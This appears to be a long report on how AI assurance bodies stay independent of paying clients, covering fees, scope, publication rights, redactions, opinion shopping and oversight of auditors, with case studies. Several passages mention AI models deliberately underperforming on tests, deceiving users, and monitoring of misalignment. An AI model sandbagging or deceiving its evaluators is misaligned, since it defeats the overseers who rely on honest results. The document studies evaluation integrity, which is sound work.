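The client wanted a higher rating but gave no written support for its objection. Egan told the analyst who had proposed BBB+ to develop a new rating tool. Twelve days after the first vote, Egan and a different analyst used the tool to raise the rating to A-, although the first analyst still recommended BBB+. The compliance officer learned more than a month later that the committee's members had changed, and warned that this could look like "shuffling people around for a higher rating".

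The agency had also exceeded the 10% revenue limit. One client supplied 13.9% of its net revenue in 2017, and the agency recorded a $538,000 liability for "excess revenue refundable", exactly enough to bring the client's share down to 10%. The SEC found no proper basis for that entry. For these and other violations, Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty and Egan paid $300,000. The agency also had to bar Egan from taking any part in its ratings or methods.

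Suppose an AI certifier has a managing director, two salespeople, a technical manager, five auditors and an administrator. It cannot create a separate department for every function, but it can restrict the managing director to either sales or testing and certification. It can also bring in an outside specialist to make certification decisions and another outsider to serve part-time on its board.

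| Part of the firewall | What the ten-person certifier can do |
|---|---|
| Reporting lines | The managing director handles sales and stays out of audits and decisions. The outside board member must approve any pay cut or dismissal of the technical manager. |
| Price and audit time | Salespeople use a fixed daily rate. The technical manager sets the number of days before the quotation goes out. |
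| Choice of auditors | The technical manager follows a rota and records the reason for any departure from it. |
| Knowledge of revenue | Everyone will know who the big clients are, so the certifier caps each client's share of revenue. |
| Contact during an audit | Salespeople write only to a mailbox run by the administrator. The outside board member reads it every quarter. |
| Certification decision | The outside specialist decides, after an auditor who did not work on the case has reviewed it. |
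| Pay | Auditors receive salaries without bonuses for profit or renewals. |
| Reports of pressure | Staff contact the outside board member directly. |

The outside specialist need not be expensive, because a certifier with 40 clients on three-year certificates makes about 13 initial or renewal decisions a year. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows the certifier to contract someone to make them. Under ISO/IEC 42006, that person may have more general knowledge instead of the AI experience required of auditors, if someone else with that experience reviews the audit report.

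The cap on the share of revenue from any one client is harder to meet. A certifier whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least 11 of them to stay within the limit for rating agencies. A new certifier will probably exceed that limit for a while, and should at least get an outside review of its largest client's audit. Auditors who review one another's work may also go easy on each other because they expect to swap roles on the next case.

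### An account manager asks for a downgrade

In the earlier invented example of a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the lead auditor finds that the company replaced its ranking model in March without assessing how the new model could affect applicants. The auditor records a major nonconformity, which the company must correct before it can get a certificate.

The company calls its account manager at the certifier to say that a customer will sign a $2 million contract if the certificate arrives by the end of the month. The account manager emails the lead auditor to say that the company has fixed most of the problem and to ask whether the finding could be classified as minor.

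The auditor forwards the email to the certifier's compliance officer without discussing the grade. The officer logs it, tells the account manager to stay out of the case until the decision is made, and invites the company to send any new evidence directly to the audit team. The company sends test results for the new model, but these measure accuracy, not the effect on different groups of applicants. The auditor keeps the finding graded as major and records that the company disagrees.

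A reviewer who did not work on the audit checks the finding and the new evidence without seeing the value of the customer contract. The company completes the missing assessment in five weeks, and the auditor verifies it. The decision-maker then grants the certificate, but the customer's deadline has passed and the certifier may lose the client at renewal.

If the company had instead produced a full assessment that someone had misfiled, the auditor should have changed the finding. A client can apply pressure and offer useful evidence at the same time, as an issuer did when it urged S&P's analysts to examine a real feature of its deal. The file should therefore show which document changed the grade, who assessed it and when.

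Under a policy like Morningstar's, the account manager's email would not have broken any internal rule because it did not discuss fees. The auditor could have changed the grade without telling anyone about the request. Under S&P's old policy, a compliance official might have deleted the reference to the $2 million contract and forwarded the rest, followed by four more urgent emails and a late call. The managing director might then have asked whether the team had considered every way to make the finding minor. The compliance officer should log that question too and send it to the outside board member.

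## Writing the contract: fees, scope and publication

The account manager in the last example intervened after the auditor had made a finding. A client can shape the result months earlier through the contract, without contacting any auditor. Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants hires a tester under a contract that covers only the English version, allows five days of testing and lets the company decide whether anyone else sees the report. The tester's staff could follow every firewall rule and still produce a report that misleads its readers.

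Accredited certifiers have less room to accept such terms, because ISO's rules govern much of the scope and length of an audit. Evaluators of frontier models usually negotiate each engagement separately. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for the auditor who will accept the terms most favorable to it. Evaluators have started to set their own minimum conditions in a standard called AEF-1.

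### Fees and the timing of payment

Several laws ban contingent fees, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company never makes payment depend on results. But a fixed fee can still give the client leverage if part of it is due late in the engagement. Suppose a tester charges $200,000, with 40% payable when the client "accepts" the report. If the client dislikes a finding, it can withhold $80,000 by complaining about the quality of the work, without mentioning the finding.

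Paying the whole fee before testing starts removes the client's leverage over the tester, but leaves the client exposed if the tester does a poor job. As a compromise, the client can pay in stages, on fixed dates or when the tester completes a defined piece of work, such as handing over raw test results. If the client wants to keep some money back, a neutral third party can hold it and release it once the tester delivers a report that covers the agreed scope, whatever its conclusions.

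The size of the fee also matters because, as in certification, a tight fixed price can leave the tester unpaid for investigating unexpected findings. The contract can set aside, say, a fifth of the budget for follow-up work at the tester's sole discretion.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, and some decline. It pays them directly, subsidises their use of its models with credits, or both. If a tester relies on credits, the contract should set the amount at the start, because otherwise the client could end the testing by letting the credits run out.

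*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the earliest paid audits of an AI company to disclose its terms. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the software of pymetrics, which sold games that employers used to screen job applicants. Pymetrics paid the university a little over $100,000. The researchers protected themselves by taking the money in advance and securing the right to publish whatever they found. Pymetrics got a chance to fix problems before publication.

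These terms dealt well with the fee, but readers still had reasons for caution. Four pymetrics employees, including its chief executive, were co-authors of the paper. The audit was also narrow. It checked whether pymetrics did what it claimed to do to prevent its models from favouring one sex or ethnic group, using the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. It did not establish whether the games identified people who would be good at the job. Pymetrics could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and an employer might easily have assumed that the audit covered both questions.

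### Who sets the scope

The client has a fair claim to influence the scope, since it is paying and knows its own systems. But it also knows where the problems are and could keep them out of scope. In the simplest contract, the client writes a list of questions and the assessor answers them. In a stronger version, the two sides agree on a starting scope, but the assessor can widen it when evidence points outside it. Brundage and colleagues favour this approach and want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, instead of only validating the ones the company has chosen.

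The assessor's right to widen the scope needs a limit, or the client can't estimate the cost. The contract could let the assessor follow any lead that bears on the original question but require the client's consent for a new subject. If the client refuses, the assessor should record the subject and the refusal in the report. Otherwise the client can narrow the assessment without readers knowing.

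Sometimes the client also chooses the method. When OpenAI prepared to release its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the large developers have the necessary infrastructure. The assessors' recommendations changed the final process, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. This is a sensible use of outsiders' time, but a method review depends on the client's own experiments. The report should make this clear so that readers don't mistake the review for an independent test.

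In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to letting companies' claims define an audit's scope. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions. An auditor who only verifies such claims could do so perfectly and still miss the main danger. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, which calls for a contract that specifies the subject and level of access but few of the tests.

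### Time and access

An evaluator with two days and a public chatbot will find less than one with two months and the model's internal records. The contract should therefore specify which version of the model the evaluator will test, with which safeguards switched on, and for how long. OpenAI has given some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to the model's written reasoning, where signs of deliberate underperformance may appear. If a client provides such access late, the report deadline should move back by the same amount of time so that the delay doesn't shorten the test.

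METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of how dangerous its models are, shows how much the terms can vary for one client within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. For a second assessment, published in November, Anthropic supplied internal measurements of training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. The October review could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, and the access given for the second assessment let METR also look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

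### Correcting facts and editing conclusions

Every assessor makes mistakes, and the client is often the first to spot them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. This is difficult because a client can use the same comment to correct an error and to press for a different conclusion. A client who says "You tested the wrong version" is correcting a fact, but one who says "Your description of the failure as serious is inaccurate" is asking for a new conclusion, even if the client files the comment under factual accuracy.

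A contract can give the client one round of written comments on the draft, due within a fixed period. Each comment must refer to a particular passage and be supported by evidence. The assessor then decides what to change and keeps both the comments and the earlier draft, as a certifier should when a finding's grade changes.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise its report, which would have made METR's criticisms look mistaken to anyone who read only the new version. METR therefore published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences,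 and advised readers to start with the original.

This clause is worth copying because the client also benefits. It can correct its report and get credit for doing so, but the original finding remains. An earlier METR review, in October 2025, was less orderly. METR obtained further evidence while reading drafts of an Anthropic report, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Such exchanges probably improve both documents, but they also make the assessor partly an editor of the work it is judging.

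### OpenAI's published terms

In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which few developers have done. One excerpt lets testers use their results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, they disclose no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

Confidential information includes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and anything a tester discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model deceives its users. If OpenAI releases the model by the proposed publication date, this part of the definition no longer covers the finding, although OpenAI must still approve the text. The finding remains confidential under this definition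 if OpenAI shelves the model. Abandoned models may have the most alarming results, and OpenAI may also keep using a model internally that it never sells.

A second excerpt makes all of the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential. A third is less strict, and its different wording suggests that it comes from another contract. Its duty of confidentiality mostly ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and it does not restrict non-commercial research based only on publicly available versions.

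OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts give OpenAI broader power, because they require approval without listing grounds for refusal or setting a deadline for an answer. OpenAI has clearly approved some work, including reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1. Outsiders cannot tell from those reports how many others OpenAI turned down, or how many the testers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

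A narrower clause would protect the same secrets. The client could have 20 working days to mark passages that reveal trade secrets, security weaknesses or personal data, but would have no say over the rest. If it didn't respond in that time, it would be treated as having consented to publication.

### Redactions, and telling readers about them

METR's October review is an unusual case of an assessor criticising a client that could have suppressed the criticism. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state at the top of the review that Anthropic did neither, and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

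The important redactions were in Anthropic's own report. METR, which had read the internal version, told readers that examples missing from the public one had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could therefore tell that the missing examples were unfavorable without seeing them. This is much more useful than a blacked-out paragraph, which readers will assume to be harmless or damning depending on how trusting they are.

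Even an unused veto is a problem, because a reviewer who knows that the client can block publication may soften a sentence before the client reads it, and no statement about redactions would reveal that. Anthropic has since moved away from this arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that six people had received this access and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

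Giving up a veto over publication does little to protect the assessor's independence if the client keeps a broad right to redact. Anthropic kept such a right for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, particularly in an assessment of how fast AI research is speeding up, but readers cannot check it.

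METR could share its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One of the assessment's central conclusions was that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, so readers largely have to trust METR on this point. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

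Cotra argued in September that publishing the evidence makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators, because other scientists can judge the work. The November assessment was a setback by that standard, because an evaluator with a weaker reputation could have published the same conclusions with the same gaps, and outsiders could not have told the two assessments apart.

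A client can also mislead without redacting the assessor's work. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor can compare the public and private versions in this way only if the contract lets it see both and comment publicly on the difference.

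When redactions don't affect the conclusions, the assessor can say so in one sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four had been important to its conclusions. A contract should guarantee the assessor's right to say publicly whether redactions affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report even when the public gets a redacted one.

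### FrontierMath and secret sponsorship

Some contracts keep the relationship itself secret. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, written with help from more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

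Most readers learned of this in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but Besiroglu described the promise as a verbal agreement.

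Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was completing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the answers. Epoch can use that set to check whether a model does suspiciously better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen. Epoch also promised to be more open about future collaborations.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the discrepancy is not evidence that OpenAI cheated. But because of the secrecy, even people with good reason to trust Epoch began to wonder about an innocent discrepancy. A contract can keep the price of an engagement confidential, but it should always allow the assessor to name the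 sponsor and put any promise about the test material in writing.

### Abandoned assessments and opinion shopping

A client that cannot change a report may still be able to prevent or withhold it. It can end the contract early, decline to renew it, or hire several assessors and publish only the most flattering result. Approaching several assessors, or replacing one, to get a favourable result is called opinion shopping.

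Shopping for a favourable assessor can work even when every assessor is honest. Suppose a system is unsafe and each competent assessor has a 20% chance of missing the problem. A client that can keep hiring assessors until one passes the system raises its chance of an undeserved pass from 20% with one assessor to 49% with three and 67% with five, assuming their mistakes are independent. The public sees one favourable report from a reputable firm. Brundage and colleagues note that today's assessments rarely give readers enough detail to know whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

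The most direct remedy is for the assessor to register the client, system and scope of each assessment before it begins, and later publish either a result or a notice that the work stopped. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. If the client ends the engagement early, the contract should also let the assessor keep its fee for finished work and publish what it has found. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor writes a letter saying whether it accepts the company's account. AI developers have no equivalent duty when they change evaluators.

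An assessor on a one-year contract has to please the client every year to be renewed. A three-year contract with fixed fees gives it two years in which a harsh report does little to threaten its income. The client's board, not the team under assessment, should decide whether to renew.

The collapse of a dam near Brumadinho in Brazil shows what can happen when a client is free to look for another firm to certify its safety. The dam held back waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. Brazilian rules required an outside firm to declare such dams stable, but let the mine's owner choose and pay that firm. The dam gave way on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people.

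Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais gave the following account when they charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020. A consultancy called Potamos had calculated a safety margin for the dam well below the level recommended by experts advising Vale, and Vale turned to TÜV SÜD, the Brazilian arm of a German certification company. TÜV SÜD calculated a margin of 1.09, against a recommended 1.3, but still declared the dam stable in June 2018. Another engineering firm, Tractebel, was responsible for the next regular inspection and would not sign a stability declaration. Vale reportedly replaced it, and TÜV SÜD signed again in September, four months before the collapse.

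In May 2018, TÜV SÜD engineer Makoto Namba wrote to colleagues that Vale would push them against the wall and ask whether they would sign even if the dam failed the test. Prosecutors argued that TÜV SÜD also wanted to protect its other contracts with Vale. Both companies have denied criminal responsibility, and the charges are not court findings.

A firewall inside TÜV SÜD would have done little to stop Vale from replacing a firm that refused to sign. Tractebel's engineers apparently resisted the pressure, but they lost the work because they refused, and Vale still got its certificate. Their refusal might have had more effect if the contract had required Tractebel to send its reasons to the mining regulator and to any proposed replacement before Vale could make the appointment.

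## Checking that the separation works

An assessor can adopt a careful firewall policy and then ignore it. Clients, accreditation bodies and other auditors watch for this, but each sees only part of the work, and some depend on the assessor for fees or information.

### Who watches, and what they can see

A certifier consults interested parties about its impartiality, often through a committee, but they usually know only what its managers tell them. They may read a summary of the threat register without seeing a client file. The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 allowed a committee to take independent action, such as informing the accreditation body, if management ignored its advice. The 2015 edition dropped that right, but a certifier can restore it in its committee's rules. The certifier could also let members choose a few client files to read under a confidentiality agreement.

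Internal auditors can read emails, pay records and earlier drafts of audit reports. ISO/IEC 17021-1 normally requires an internal audit every 12 months and bars people from auditing their own work. But internal auditors answer to the managers whose conduct may be in question, and at a ten-person certifier they also share an office with the people they check.

Accreditation bodies use three main methods. They review the certifier's documents, visit its offices to read client files and interview staff, and send an assessor to watch its auditors at work on a client's premises. Watching an audit helps the assessor judge whether auditors know the subject and ask difficult questions. But everyone present knows that the accreditation body is watching, and an account manager may call after the assessor has left to ask for a finding to be downgraded. The office visit is more likely to reveal that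 call, provided someone recorded it and the assessor picks the right file.

The document review is the easiest stage for outsiders to examine, because NABCB, the Indian accreditation board, publishes its checklist for AI certifiers. The certifier lists the document and section that deal with each clause of the standards, and NABCB's assessor marks "yes" or "no" beside it and can add comments. The form has dates for two rounds of responses, so a certifier can amend a document that falls short.

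| Subject | What the certifier can show on paper | What only files, interviews or visits can show |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | A policy that forbids it | Whether a manager asked an auditor to soften a finding |
| Conflicts of interest | A process for identifying and treating them | Whether staff disclosed the ones they knew about |
| Income | An analysis of revenue by source | How managers treat the largest client |
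| Branches and franchisees | A procedure for controlling them | What a local agent promises customers |
| Liability | An insurance contract | Whether the insurer would pay after a careless audit |

The last row is based on ISO/IEC 42006, which requires a certifier's insurance cover to be proportionate to its clients' turnover. This could give an insurer a reason to watch the certifier too. For most of the other rows, a "yes" confirms little more than that a suitable document exists. Morningstar, for example, could have listed its firewall policy.

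Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that there will "always be the perception of loss of impartiality" when clients pay. Sullivan responds that accreditors oversee the audit firms and make them follow the rules. But certifiers pay their accreditors, so accreditation also follows the client-pays model.

European law limits the pressure on accreditation bodies to be lenient by giving each country a single non-profit body and stopping these bodies from competing with one another. Elsewhere, certifiers have more choice. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) lists Schellman, a certifier based in Florida, as accredited in Britain. Certifiers may seek foreign accreditation for good reasons, such as customers who recognise it, but the option also makes it easier to leave a strict accreditor. Accreditation bodies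 that recognise one another's work also evaluate one another, though they have some interest in preserving the arrangement.

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must have another accountant review their work every three years under the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) programme, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The firm usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Since 28 February 2026, a national committee has had to administer the reviews of firms closely aligned with a business that is not an accounting firm. OSCPA's *National PRC Administration Requirement Update Announced* (2026) describes this as a temporary measure that the AICPA expects to last no more than a year.

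### Warning signs in the numbers

A certifier can also check its own results for signs of commercial pressure. Suppose one reviews its last 200 audits, of which 40 were for high-fee clients. It counts an audit as a pass if the final report contains no major nonconformity. It also runs a chatbot test with a pass mark of 70. The figures below are invented, and the third column gives the probability of a result at least this far from the expected one if only chance were at work.

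| Warning sign | Result | Probability by chance | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fee clients pass more often | 36 of 40 passed (90%), against 128 of 160 others (80%) | 14% | Large companies may have better controls |
| Reviewers downgrade more of their findings | 6 of 10 major findings became minor, against 8 of 40 | 2% | Large companies may find missing evidence faster |
| Their audits are shorter than the norm | 7 of 40 were at least a fifth shorter than technical staff had calculated, against 14 of 160 | 11% | Some clients may have simpler systems than expected |
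| Scores bunch just above the pass mark | 16 scores of 70–74, but only 4 of 65–69 | 1% | Clients may fix problems and retake the test |
| Clients refused elsewhere pass here | 11 of 12 passed, when 80% would be normal | 48% | They may have corrected the problem |

The ten-point gap in pass rates looks suspicious but could easily be chance. The certifier would need about 200 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between pass rates of 80% and 90%, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. About 50 in each group would be enough for a gap between 75% and 95%. A certifier with 40 clients, audited once a year and split evenly between the groups, would need ten years to collect 200 audits in each. It would need even longer in practice, because repeated audits of the same company provide less information than audits of different ones.

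The downgrades among the 50 major findings are a better guide to where to look than the 200 pass-or-fail results. If no audit produced more than one major finding, the auditors originally reported one in a quarter of audits in both groups (10 of 40 and 40 of 160). The whole difference in pass rates therefore arose afterwards, when reviewers changed the grades.

These signs still do not prove misconduct. Checking five independent signs at the 5% threshold gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The sensible next step is to read the six downgraded files, looking for the evidence behind each change and for contact with sales staff shortly before it. For bunched scores, a second tester can mark the same answers without knowing the first score or the client's name. Repeating the assessment itself is a stronger check, and researchers did this with pollution readings in the Indian state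 of Gujarat.

If auditors know that downgrades are being tracked, those who feel pressure may grade a finding as minor from the start. Most certifiers do too few audits to detect anything but a large bias, so accreditation bodies are better placed to do this work. They could collect the same five figures from every certifier they oversee.

### PIP: eight visits and no invoices

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP needed approval from a notified body to sell the implants in the EU. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm separate from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam.

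TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design file and its quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that implants matched the design. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors came. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010 while looking into reports of ruptured implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

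The EU directive then in force allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits but did not oblige them to. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In a different case in 2020, the German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable for failing in its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court.

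In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. One issue in the litigation was whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it.

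TÜV Rheinland's auditors saw what PIP had prepared for them, so keeping them away from the salespeople would not have exposed the fraud. An AI certifier can face the same problem. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could show auditors a carefully tested model while its customers use another. The equivalent of PIP's invoices would be the cloud provider's records of which model ran on which dates.

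For many medical devices, EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets certifiers audit at short notice, for instance to investigate a complaint, but does not require routine surprise visits.

### Delve: who wrote the report?

Delve, an American start-up, sold software that prepared companies for SOC 2 reports and for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It promised to use AI agents to cut months of work to days. In 2025 investors valued it at $300 million. Delve could introduce clients to an assessor but was not one itself.

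On 18 March 2026, a former client using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of fraud. According to Sherry's article for Inc., *The Delve Scandal*, DeepDelver accused the company of fabricating evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and of using "Indian certification mills" to approve reports without proper checks. In *Delve*, DeepDelver also alleged that the company broke the accounting profession's rules by acting as the auditor itself and drafting assessments in advance. The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly linked to hundreds of SOC 2 reports with identical wording about how well the clients' controls worked. Sherry noted speculation that DeepDelver was connected to a competitor.

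Two days later, in *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied that it issued reports. It said licensed, independent auditors did that, and clients could bring their own or choose one from Delve's network. It attributed the similar wording to standard controls and described its pre-filled board minutes as templates for clients to edit. But in the process Delve described, clients received a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors independently tested the controls. An auditor who starts testing after the client has seen a draft has a reason to confirm the draft rather than contradict it.

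By early April the company's tone had changed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering all active clients free re-audits and halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows. It would also ensure that clients and their auditors communicated directly. These changes suggest that Delve had been more involved in the audits than its first reply implied. Kaushik still rejected the fraud claims, and alleged that someone had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign.

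The auditors' role remains disputed. Delve's defence depended on the auditors having tested the controls properly, but DeepDelver said they had not. One audit firm, Accorp, publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called this "parting ways". Several clients left or ordered new audits. One of them, Wispr Flow, said its own review had found gaps between its policies and its practices. Those gaps are consistent with a weak audit but don't prove that anyone invented evidence. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the claims against Delve as allegations.

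Even if every allegation is false, the arrangement shows a gap in the usual safeguards. An audit firm may cap each client's share of its revenue and still get most of its work through one software platform. If the platform sends it 200 clients, losing one hardly matters, but the firm could lose all 200 if it gets a reputation for slow or strict audits. A threat register should treat such a platform as a single large client.

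The AICPA has since told peer reviewers how to look for this kind of problem, without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If an audit firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may select about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. They look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The comparison can reveal standard wording that looks normal in a single report.

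### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and read the working papers behind them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding a fee.

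The AI version would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialties, and separately funded analysis of the quality of published audits. These proposals would go well beyond California's registry of AI auditors.

Inspectors need standards to inspect against, but Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that there were "no hard standards" for what counts as sufficient testing. If the new body starts work before standards exist, it might end up checking paperwork, because that is the part it could judge. Until then, it could inspect contracts, revenue and changes to draft reports.

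A body that inspects AI assurance firms would also have to recruit from the small field it inspected, and some inspectors would expect to return there. For example, between 2015 and 2017 KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, planned to inspect. It had help from former PCAOB staff it had hired and one person who still worked there. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

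A public inspector can also be politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate. An inspector's success would also be hard to measure. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the PCAOB's 2025 inspections found far fewer audits with insufficient evidence than in 2024. Audits may have improved, but the inspectors do not choose their files at random, so a different selection could also have lowered the number.

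Because there are so few frontier developers, a government could instead send its own evaluators to inspect them directly. That would remove a layer of oversight, but the government's technical staff would have to do all the work. Inspecting the auditors makes more sense if the market grows to include many assessors and hundreds of smaller AI companies, because no public agency could check every company itself.

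### What a buyer can look up

Buyers cannot leave all of this checking to regulators. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if a supplier's certificate turns out to be worthless, the companies that relied on it may be liable. But Brown finds that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" among AI assessors. Buyers can answer some of their questions from public records if they read them closely.

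An accreditation body's schedule lists the standards a certifier is accredited to certify against. Schellman's British schedule of May 2022 listed ISO/IEC 27001 but could not have listed ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO had not yet published. "Accredited certifier" therefore means little until the buyer has checked that the accreditation covers the right standard. The American accreditation body ANAB publishes the names of certifiers it has suspended and those whose accreditation has ended, but many entries give only "Voluntary" as the reason. A buyer can't tell from that word whether a certifier changed its business plans or left before a dispute got worse.

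The buyer should read the auditor's opinion and the exceptions in a SOC 2 report, because the report is not a certificate. SOC 2 Auditors' *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?* advises buyers to look up the result of the audit firm's peer review, not just confirm that the firm is enrolled. The possible results are pass, pass with deficiency and fail.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
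|---|---|
| Is the certificate valid, and does it cover the system I am buying? | The certifier must confirm its status and scope on request. |
| Is the certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001? | The accreditation body's current schedule for that certifier |
| Has it lost its accreditation, or had it suspended? | The accreditation body's lists, though the reasons may be vague |
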